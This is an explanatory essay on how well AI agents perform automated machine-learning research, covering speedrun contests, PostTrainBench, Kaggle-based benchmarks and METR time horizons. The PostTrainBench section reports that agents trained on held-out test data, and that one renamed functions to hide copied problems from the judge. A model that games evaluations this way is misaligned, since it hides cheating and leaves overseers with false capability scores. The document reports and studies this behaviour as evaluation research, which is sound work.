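A direction that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00, where it stays. Many contest entries vary this step. For example, NorMuon rescales the matrix after the iteration, and MuonEq rescales it before.

### The May 2026 experiment

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the AI company let two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, work on Track 3 for two weeks using its idle computers. The agents could read the contest's public submissions. According to the company's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* archive, the reference optimiser needed 3,500 steps and the best public record at the start was 3,225.

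| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First run, including a round that began with an exchange of notes | 3,100 | 3,205 |
| Run restricted to new ideas | No improvement on the baseline | No improvement on the baseline |
| Second run | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third run, after the human record had fallen to 2,990 | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Both agents therefore beat the human record, Claude Code by 60 steps, or 2%. This took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. The average run used 1.4 GPU-hours, or about ten minutes on a machine with eight GPUs.

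Much of the winning recipe came from people. Its main component, Contra-Muon, was another participant's public work. Claude Code found it only because the team had to restart the agent, which then looked at the public submissions again. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions once a run had begun. The team stepped in about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing. In an important early correction, the team told the agents to keep improving on each new record, because they had taken their goal to be beating 3,500 steps.

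Prime Intellect concludes that agents are very good at tuning and at combining known methods but struggle to think of new ones. The best evidence for this is the run restricted to new ideas, in which both agents produced a fair range of proposals but could not make any of them work.

Some of the agents' failures were in ordinary experimental practice. When they tried a new optimiser, they sometimes adjusted the settings specific to it without first retuning the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. They abandoned an optimiser called SOAP this way in the first run, but both final recipes use a form of it. They also kept adding components and seldom tested whether the old ones still helped. A thorough round of removing parts from Claude Code's last recipe, with some retuning, saved about 20 steps, a third of its winning margin.

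METR (2026) warns that it is hard to judge how much agents contribute to problems like this one compared with humans' efforts, and that people are more likely to report successes than failures.

### The same contest without the internet

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, is a better test because it also includes failures. The company ran 18 models on the same track for a total of 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. The agents had no internet access, started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and were told only that a better method existed. By then the claimed human record was 2,600 steps.

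No model matched the record. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came closest with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 36%, and several models less than 10%. GPT-5.5 got down to only 3,234 steps, although it had reached 2,950 in May. It had about a day this time instead of two weeks, but it also could no longer draw on other people's ideas, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

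All 18 models had the same scorer, so the scorer can't explain why one closed 82% of the gap and another 7%. The number of attempts can't explain it either, because the ranking barely changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. The models found similar ideas, and the best ones differed in how they tested them. In CompoundingKernel's kernel search, by contrast, more attempts made up for choices that were no better.

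The score is noisy because training the same recipe from a different random starting point slightly changes the final loss. To claim a record, an agent therefore had to train its recipe eight times and get an average below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at about one in a thousand. The average of *n* runs varies by σ/√*n*, where σ is the variation between single runs, so the 0.00141 margin implies a σ of roughly 0.0013. Detecting an improvement half as large with the same confidence would take four times as many runs. Each run takes minutes, so getting a reliable score can take hours.

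Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or mistook a bug in their own code for proof that the idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful method because of its coding errors. Stronger models reran tests that gave borderline results and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

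Tests that used less compute than a training run could also mislead. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, found that the Newton–Schulz step in its recipe left the directions uneven, with strengths between 0.68 and 1.13. It calculated new coefficients that brought all the strengths within 0.1% of 1. But when it trained a model with the new coefficients, the loss was slightly worse, which only a training run could have shown.

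None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or of the contest, which rewards small gains on a good baseline. It also mentions a related test by the firm Intology, in which agents with under three days and no internet access recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

### Post-training

After its main training run, a model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training turns this "base" model into a useful assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. They often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scorer rewards the better ones.

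*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training. Each run pairs one of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with one of seven tests. The agent gets ten hours on a single GPU and full internet access, but no starting code or data. It may not train on the test's questions or submit a different model. If a language model judge finds that it did either, the run gets the base model's score.

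*PostTrainBench* compares the agents' results with the versions that the developers released after their own post-training. On a weighted average over all seven tests, those official versions score 51.1% and the unmodified base models 7.5%. In the original March results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The version of the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning raises the best result to 27.9%, which closes a little under half of the gap between the base models and the official versions. Progress has been quick, given that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%.

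The March results are less impressive when broken down by test. The table also shows the base models' scores with a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training.

| Test | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
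| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |

On function calling, where a model must write a correctly formatted request to another program, Opus 4.6 raised scores most of the way to those of the official versions. On the other six tests, ten hours of its work achieved about as much as putting some examples in the prompt. Under the benchmark's weighting, function calling accounts for all of Opus 4.6's lead over the prompted base models.

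The plausible reason Rank and colleagues give is that base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format, which a small amount of fine-tuning fixes. The problem is clear on GPQA, where the base models score 8.5% even though the questions are multiple choice and guessing would score 25%. Teaching a model to reason through competition mathematics is much harder than fixing its answer format.

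Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is generous in describing the average score as a measure of broad post-training competence. Each run trains a model for a single test, so even a perfect average would come from 28 specialized models, whereas the developers' versions each have to handle conversation, code, several languages and safety.

### Where agents beat the developers

Agents did beat the developers' own versions on some pairings of model and test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. On the same test, an agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. The SmolLM3 result is more impressive because Hugging Face had trained its version specifically to use tools, while Google was building a general assistant.

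Rank and colleagues also count a win on GPQA, where an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's version scored 31%. The test has 448 questions, so a score near 33% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A two-point gap could easily be chance, especially when the agent's score is the best of many runs.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test itself, partly because the public dataset labels its test questions as training data. Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 12 of its 84 runs, and in one case renamed functions in a way that hid copied problems. The judge caught these runs, but Rank and colleagues accept that it may have missed others. These cases don't show that the winning runs cheated, but they do mean that a quick automatic score for a trained model needs more checking for cheating than a kernel's running time does.

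### Whether slow feedback explains the losses

Agents improved on an expert's project when runs took five minutes, narrowly beat the speedrun record when runs took ten minutes, and fell well short of the developers when a run could take hours. This is the pattern we would expect if agents do better when scoring is fast.

One run from PostTrainBench shows how slow feedback hurts. Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma's programming ability. It started training on 203,178 examples, but hit a time limit after nearly six hours with 38% of the training done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and scored 28.7%, and trained again on 30,000 and scored 37.3%, with well under an hour left. The first bad guess had used more than half of its time, while in autoresearch the same mistake would have taken five minutes.

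But slow feedback can't be the whole explanation, because many agents didn't use the time they had. Several stopped after two or three hours. On average, Opus 4.5 made little progress after the fifth hour, and when Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often finished before the tenth. Results also vary widely between tests with the same time limit. Given ten hours for each, Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap to the official versions on function calling but only 9% on creative writing.

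The range of choices seems to matter at least as much. In the speedrun, an agent can alter only the optimiser and a few settings. In PostTrainBench, it has to find data, choose a training method and decide when to stop. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and most wrote several versions of the same script with different data or settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning with a scorer, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 3% of its tasks. The agents were again tuning a familiar method, but this time it did not bring them close to the official scores. Rank and colleagues think that getting close probably requires reinforcement learning, imitation of a stronger model, or something new.

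The baselines also differ, because a speedrun entrant has roughly the same tools as an agent, while the developers' versions used as the baseline in PostTrainBench took teams of specialists and thousands of GPU-hours. Nobody has reported what one good engineer could do with a single GPU in ten hours, so PostTrainBench can show that agents fall short of a company's finished product but can't yet show whether they fall short of an engineer with the same GPU and time limit.

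### From small models to large ones

Karpathy said that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. If feedback is slow, they can use a faster proxy, "such as training a smaller network" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Companies have a strong reason to use such proxies, because the compute needed for a training run grows roughly with the size of the model times the amount of data. A model ten times as large trained on ten times the data needs 100 times the compute, so Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs would take 1.4 million GPU-hours at that scale instead of 14,000.

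The substitute works only if the recipe that is better on a small model is also better on a large one. Suppose that recipe A gives a loss of 3.28 on a small model, falling by 0.20 with each tenfold increase in size, while recipe B gives 3.30, falling by 0.22. B matches A at ten times the size and is better at every larger size. An agent that trains only the small model will choose A, and more experiments at that size will only make it more confident. Settings can also fail to carry over for simpler reasons. The best learning rate often changes with model size, and a finely tuned combination may depend on details of the model it was tuned on.

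Some evidence suggests that gains carry over to slightly larger models. Karpathy reported that about 20 changes autoresearch found on a 12-layer model also improved a 24-layer one, and together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and both of Karpathy's models are tiny by commercial standards. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from the speedrun would scale up or be used in real training.

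For post-training, the best evidence from a real product is a company's own account. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. They add that the 81-page technical document released with the models doesn't mention this contribution. Saving weeks on a commercial model would be a much bigger result than anything in PostTrainBench, but people may still have made all the important choices.

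## The view that familiarity decides: standard modelling against new methods

In the speedrun, Prime Intellect's agents broke the human record by tuning and combining published optimisers, but made no progress when the company restricted them to new ideas. Both attempts used the same scorer. On the familiarity view, agents in general win when well-known techniques are enough for the task and lose when it needs an idea nobody has written down, however quickly and reliably a program can score it.

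A task can be familiar in two senses. A model's training data may have included the winning solution to that task, in which case its score would poorly predict its performance on other tasks. Or the training data may have covered only the general techniques that any trained engineer knows. The view that familiarity decides is about general techniques, so its supporters have to show that agents aren't winning by remembering solutions.

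### Kaggle contests

Most of the evidence on standard modelling comes from Kaggle contests, in which the host supplies data, a description and a metric, and entrants build predictive models. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past contests into a test for agents. The OpenAI team chose the contests by hand from 586 candidates, and the data they use include images, text, tables and sound. An agent normally has 24 hours and one GPU.

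The agent can check that its file of predictions has the right format, but it never sees its test score, so it has to grade itself on training data it has held back. These grades are useful but imperfect. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, had an agent make many independent attempts at each contest and submit the one it had graded highest. On average, the submitted attempt ranked almost seven percentile points below the best one.

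Chan and colleagues compare each submission with the contest's final leaderboard and award the medal it would have won. The top 10% of teams earn at least a bronze in contests with 1,000 or more teams, the top 100 in contests with 250 to 999, and the top 40% in smaller contests. A medal can therefore mean beating 90% of the field or only 60%. The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal.

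The rule has some odd effects. In a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that a submission scoring 0.99996 wins nothing, although it beats almost 88% of entrants.

In 2024 the best agent, o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold, won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. With eight tries at each contest, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of contests. In October 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues reached a medal rate of 78.2% in *Humanize MLE Agents* by having Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take turns on the same project. Each agent ran up to five experiments before handing over to the other, which started with a fresh context. With only six hours per contest, the pair won gold in 53.8% of attempts and beat the median human team in 90.7%. The best agent working alone won medals in 72.4% of attempts.

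When GPT-5.6 Sol went first instead, the same pair won medals in 73.3% of contests, so a gap of a few points between two systems on this benchmark may mean very little.

Agents' results differ far more between contests than between runs. ScienceFlow, another agent system, won medals in 70.2% of its attempts. If every contest were equally hard for it, three attempts at each would have produced at least one medal in about 97% of contests. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports at least one medal in only 54 of the 75 contests, or 72%. The outcome therefore depends on something about the contest, since the system wins nearly every time on some and never on others.

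### Known techniques and trial and error

The familiarity view implies that an agent with better knowledge of existing methods should do well before it has received any feedback. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by comparing three agents on the 22 easiest contests, with the same models and time limit. One wrote code and improved it. Another first searched for relevant methods. The third, Pro² Agent, examined the data and hardware to identify what was likely to limit its score, then searched for methods that dealt with those problems.

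| Agent | Medal rate of first complete solution | Medal rate after five scored solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and revises code | 12.1% | 30.3% |
| Searches for methods first | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| Diagnoses problems, then searches | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The third agent's first solution won medals almost twice as often as the best of the plain agent's first five solutions. This is strong evidence that choosing a suitable known method can help more than several rounds of trial and error. However, winning solutions to many of these contests are online. The rules forbid agents to read them, but a search for methods could still return something similar.

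Familiarity with the methods isn't enough, though. Brilliantov and colleagues compared two ways of using the same model within the same six-hour limit. In one, the model received a description of the task and data, wrote a complete program, and saw the error message if the program crashed. In the other, it could explore the files, run code and debug as it went. The strongest models did much better with the second approach, although they were no more familiar with the methods. Feedback similarly helped MaxKernel's agents write GPU kernels.

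Brilliantov and colleagues also found that elaborate scaffolds added little. With every leading model they tried, a single long session with basic tools matched or beat four specialised systems. The weakest model, however, did somewhat better with a scaffold that spelled out the workflow. This suggests that stronger models have already learned the usual procedure for such work.

That procedure won a live Kaggle competition in March 2026 to predict which telecom customers would leave, according to an account on NVIDIA's developer site. A data scientist directed GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through a published playbook of exploring the data, building simple models, creating new input features and combining the results. The final entry stacked 150 models, chosen from 850, in four levels, with each level learning how best to combine the predictions of the level below.

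Nothing in this recipe is new, but agents made it possible to carry it out on a scale that few people would attempt by hand. A person also guided the entry, so the result isn't due to agents alone.

### Whether agents remember the answers

The MLE-bench contests are public, and *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) points out that many winning solutions are older than current models' training data. Models may therefore have seen these solutions in training, a problem researchers call contamination. In an early experiment, Chan and colleagues gave the base version of GPT-4 the first few rows of data from Kaggle's famous Titanic contest, and it reproduced several of the rows that followed.

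In one of two tests for contamination, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each contest. A model gives higher probabilities to text it has seen before, so they calculated the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token of the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, in which winners typically explain their methods. They found no correlation between the model's familiarity with a contest and its score there.

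They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the contests came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. But the standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the 95% range for the difference runs from a gain of about 2.2 points to a loss of about 2.4, which would be more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The data was also unchanged, and a model might recognise a contest from that alone.

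Both tests used a model that won few medals, and Chan and colleagues do not guarantee that the results would hold for later models. They also compared the code of every medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks from the same contest and found no plagiarism. This check can catch copied code, but not a remembered strategy that the agent has implemented in new code.

Evidence from ordinary software tasks is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two recent Chinese models on 89 familiar tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. Their scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points on the changed versions, though these may have been harder. One of the two, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also appears in Li and colleagues' Kaggle experiments, where it won medals in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor. Some of that increase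 could come from memory. A similar test on Kaggle contests, with a changed metric or target, would be more informative than disguising the description.

*AgentGA* (2026) notes that comparing agents that use the same model doesn't fully remove the effect of remembered solutions, because one scaffold may draw them out better than another.

Answers can also leak through the data files, independently of training. OpenAI's public *MLE-bench* repository lists four contests with this flaw. In one, entrants predict which requests for free pizza succeed, and a data field reveals the outcome. An agent that exploited all four could gain up to 5.3 points. In February 2026, one entry on the repository's leaderboard scored 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged using leaked answers. The best entry without such an acknowledgement scored 61.3%.

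Memorized solutions probably inflate today's medal rates, though nobody has measured by how much. They are unlikely to explain most of the rise since 2024, because GPT-4o could have learned from many of the same public solutions and won few medals. The telecom contest was also new, so no model could have memorized its winning solution.

### Beating the best published result

Kaggle medals compare agents with everyone who entered. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) instead compares them with the best published result. The team, mostly at Meta, took 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers. Agents had 24 hours on one GPU and received the data and the metric, but no starting code or information about the published method.

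Agents beat the published result on four tasks.

| Task | Published method and score | Agent's method and score |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another (SICK) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model: 90.5% | Two fine-tuned language models, combined by a small third model: 93.1% |
| Rate how similar two sentences are (SICK) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa with a new training objective: 0.85 | Weighted average of three language models: 0.89 |
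| Work out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | Fine-tuned T5, in a 2020 paper: 85% | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a newer model: 88% |
| Forecast ride-share data | General forecasting model, not tuned on this dataset: error 1.185 | Small recurrent network trained on the dataset: error 1.153 |

The four wins fit the familiarity view well. Three involve short pieces of English text, and all four used standard methods. On WinoGrande, the agent applied an ordinary method to a newer model. In forecasting, it trained on the dataset in question, which the record holder had not done. On the two SICK tasks, it combined several models where the published result used one. Lupidi and colleagues describe the first SICK solution as original. It is a good solution, but stacking models is routine on Kaggle, as the telecom contest shows.

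The 16 losses are harder to interpret. Many agents failed before they could have needed a new idea, because more than 40% of runs produced no valid submission. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were also weak by current standards, so the losses don't establish a limit on what agents can do in late 2026.

The wins also don't show that an agent can reliably beat the state of the art. Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold at least ten times each on every task, and counted a task as a win if any run beat the published score. Each win is therefore the best of at least 140 attempts, and only about 1.6% of results beat the published score.

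### Common and rare fields

A more direct test is to give the same agents tasks from fields that differ in how often they appear in the agents' training data. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents seven tasks, with a time limit of 40 to 120 minutes on one GPU. The agents had no internet access and had to train their models from scratch, except in image segmentation, where they could start from existing networks. Each agent attempted each task five times.

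Kampa and colleagues conclude that agents often do better in common fields, such as text and image classification, than in rarer ones, such as learning from graphs (networks of linked points, such as the atoms in a molecule). They suggest that agents rely more on patterns memorised in training than on reasoning from first principles. The table gives the results for six of the tasks, with the year of the published reference score added.

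| Task | Starting script | Best agent's average | Published reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling (bits per byte, lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.086 | 2.120 (2022) |
| Image classification | 34.3% | 69.0% | 62.7% (2019) |
| Molecular graphs (ranking score, 1 is perfect) | 0.706 | 0.778 | 0.848 (2026) |
| Tables of forest data | 80.6% | 97.2% | 96.9% (2021) |
| Forecasting (squared error, lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 | 0.375 (2022) |
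| News classification | 79.3% | 93.2% | 90.5% (2015) |

The table is only weak evidence that familiarity decides the results, because the graph task, the only one where agents fall well short, also has by far the newest reference. Agents beat a text classifier from 2015 and lost to a graph method from 2026, which could easily have happened even if they knew both fields equally well. Kampa and colleagues warn that the reference scores come from different set-ups and aren't directly comparable. Their other example of a rare field, segmentation from scratch, also fits this view poorly, because it was the one task where agents could use pretrained networks. The best agent raised its score there from 0.660 to 0.832.

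On five of the seven tasks, Kampa and colleagues trace the winning agent's lead to one unusual choice that no other agent made.

- In segmentation, Sonnet 4.6 built a model that averages its predictions over the original image and two flipped copies.
- On molecular graphs, Opus 4.6 combined shortcut connections between layers with two ways of summarising the whole graph.
- On the forest data, GPT-5.5 blended a neural network with a nearest-neighbour method and a set of decision trees.
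- In forecasting, Kimi K2.6 kept a simple linear model but trained it on absolute instead of squared errors.
- In news classification, GPT-5.5 paired a neural network with a much older word-counting method.

Kampa and colleagues call this a creativity gap, because agents reliably carried out the obvious recipe and seldom found the better, less obvious one. That seems right, but every item on the list is a known technique. The winners thought of using a known method where the others had not, which is less demanding than producing the kind of new idea that proponents of the familiarity view usually have in mind.

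The experiment also suggests that making more attempts is not enough. Agents that launched more training scripts tended to score lower. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which had the lowest overall score, launched as many as 36 in one run on the graph task, all with the same basic type of network. Opus 4.7 launched the fewest scripts and had the highest overall score. It tried several types of model and, when gains began to shrink, spent the remaining time refining the best one. With only seven agents, this pattern might just mean that weaker models launch more scripts, but Qwen's 36 near-duplicates show that extra attempts can add little.

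Knowing the latest techniques was not an advantage in itself either. On the language task, only the Kimi and Qwen agents used the modern design for a transformer, the standard type of language model. The others tuned an older design more carefully, and the best of them won. Qwen built a 24-layer model that was too big for the 40 minutes available. All of these agents knew plenty of methods, but the more successful ones chose methods that suited the data and the time limit.

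### New methods measured against human ones

None of these tasks strictly requires a new method. Research competitions at machine learning conferences come closer to requiring one, because their organisers usually choose problems that existing methods handle badly. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes MLRC-Bench, which draws seven tasks from such competitions. Each task comes with a baseline method and a program that scores improvements, so the scoring is as objective as on Kaggle.

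*MLRC-Bench* (2025) reports that the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry, at a time when agents were already winning some medals on Kaggle. A low score from early 2025 is weak evidence about current agents. The comparison does show that agents of that period could do fairly well on standard modelling and badly on research problems, even when both were scored automatically.

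*ResearchGym* (2026) instead took five published papers that conferences had singled out for presentation, kept the data, baselines and scoring code, and removed the new method. The agent had to devise its own. An agent using GPT-5 improved on the baselines in only one of 15 runs, but in a single run it also beat the published method of a 2025 paper.

The average run and the best run lead to opposite conclusions. For an engineer who needs a dependable assistant, the average matters more, and it is poor. A company with a reliable scorer and plenty of computing power may care more about the best run, as it might with GPU kernels. However, a run in which the agent develops a whole research method costs far more than timing a kernel.

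### Evidence against the view

The view would be hard to defend if agents regularly found approaches that nobody had used before. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) looks for such approaches in ten MLE-bench contests. It judges whether an approach is historically new by comparing it with the documented human solutions in Kaggle's public archives of notebooks and submissions. To compare how people and agents develop their ideas, it also follows competitors who made at least eight scored submissions over most of a contest. Seven of the ten contests had enough such competitors for this comparison.

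Both comparisons depend on what competitors chose to publish. According to the study, the strongest competitors often keep their notebooks private until the deadline, so the record of how people worked leaves out much of the best work. An agent will also look original, and may well score higher, if it uses a technique that did not exist when the contest took place. Chan and colleagues make the same point about medals. Showing that an agent had found something new would require comparing its solution with everything published to date, not only with solutions from that contest.

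Some of the agents' failures have not lasted, which is a clearer reason to doubt the view. In March, the best agent on *PostTrainBench* averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own versions of the models, and clearly beat simple prompting only on function calling. Later official results, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, put Claude Fable 5 at 41.8%, or 79% of the way from the base models to the developers' versions. In creative writing, it scored 61.5%, compared with 7.8% for Opus 4.6 and 70.2% for the developers' versions. It is still far behind the developers' versions in competition mathematics, at 13.3% against 29.2%.

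An agent's failure at a task doesn't by itself show whether the task needs new ideas or the agent is bad at using known methods. In March, agents still trailed well behind in post-training, but within months Fable 5 had closed most of the gap under the same ten-hour limit. It may have had ideas that earlier agents lacked, or it may have used known methods better. Fable 5 also closed 82% of the gap in the offline speedrun, where Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run.

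Supporters of the familiarity view can reply that this only shows how far known techniques will go, but that reply fits almost any result. Most new methods in machine learning combine or adapt old ones, as the variations on Muon do, so someone can nearly always describe an agent's success afterwards as familiar work and its failure as a lack of ideas. Kampa and colleagues' division into common and rare fields has this weakness, because they use it to explain results they had already seen.

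To predict results from familiarity, researchers would have to rate how familiar each task is before any agent attempts it. Chan and colleagues came closest with their probability test, and they found no connection between familiarity and performance. But the test measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each contest, not with the techniques that could win it, and no comparable measure exists for techniques.

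Such a rating would also have to separate familiarity from length. Chan and colleagues label a contest's difficulty by how long an experienced engineer would need to write a sensible solution, excluding training time. The easiest group would take under two hours and the hardest over ten. In Li and colleagues' best result, the medal rate falls from 84.8% in the easiest group to 62.2% in the hardest. The hardest contests may need less familiar methods, but they also need more work, and either could explain the fall.

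## The view that length and cost decide: time horizons and reproducing papers

Agents win the fewest medals in the Kaggle contests that take engineers longest. On the length view, the extra work is enough to explain this, because a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake and more earlier decisions to keep track of. Tasks therefore differ mostly in size rather than in kind, and agents should succeed at the ones they now fail as they become able to handle longer work. Cost matters too, because longer tasks use more computing, and even a capable agent fails if it exhausts its budget halfway through.

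Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work without a fatal mistake. It would finish 43% of eight-hour tasks but only about 1.5% of 40-hour ones. If the hourly figure rose to 98%, it would finish 45% of the 40-hour tasks. An agent can therefore become useful for week-long projects just by making fewer fatal mistakes.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon quantifies this idea. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, including the seven from RE-Bench. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a trading simulator with custom GPU kernels.

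METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. It then runs an agent on each task, usually six times, and records how often the agent succeeds. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}$$

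Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *H* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time *t* doubles. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

A hypothetical agent succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The odds are about 3.3 to 1 for success on the short tasks and 3.3 to 1 against it on the long ones, so the curve crosses 50% midway between them on a logarithmic scale. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, so the midpoint is two doublings up, which gives a 50% horizon of two hours. The odds fall by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling, which makes β roughly 0.6. The agent reaches an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, on tasks of about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real agents, whose 80% horizons were about a fifth as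 long as their 50% horizons.

The two hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models.

According to the same page, GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the odds of success, each run would have a roughly even chance, and only about 3% of these tasks would turn out the same way six times in a row. Something other than length therefore separates the tasks GPT-5 always completes from the ones it never does. Length predicts the average success rate well, but it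 is little help to an engineer deciding whether to hand over a particular two-hour job.

Tenfold increases in task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside this range of two to 30 minutes, the relation is close to what METR assumes. This supports using the assumption for machine learning engineering, where few jobs take less than half an hour.

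### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best agents couldn't do. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took eight hours or longer. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new version of its task suite on November 20. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the time horizon doubles roughly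 every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and they expected agents to reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon starts at a 40-hour week and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in a little over seven months, around the middle of 2027, and a working year of 2,000 hours about 13 months after that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times barely change the doubling time but can shift the horizons by a factor of two or more, so the growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves.

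### Whether long projects are made of short ones

The best argument for the length view is that very long tasks may not be a separate challenge. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes this argument in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the result of the last. A day's work is somewhat easier to divide, but the parts still affect one another. A month's work usually goes faster when different people take different pieces, and a project that would take one person years almost has to be divided.

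If this is right, most year-long tasks are collections of shorter tasks plus the work of coordinating them. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. The time horizon would stop being a useful limit, since success on very long tasks would depend on their longest indivisible piece.

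A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. Counting every mention of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but 300 readers with a few pages each could do it in minutes. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. But for software projects of several months, the two measures could differ widely, and measuring by one person's time would make agents' progress look faster than it is.

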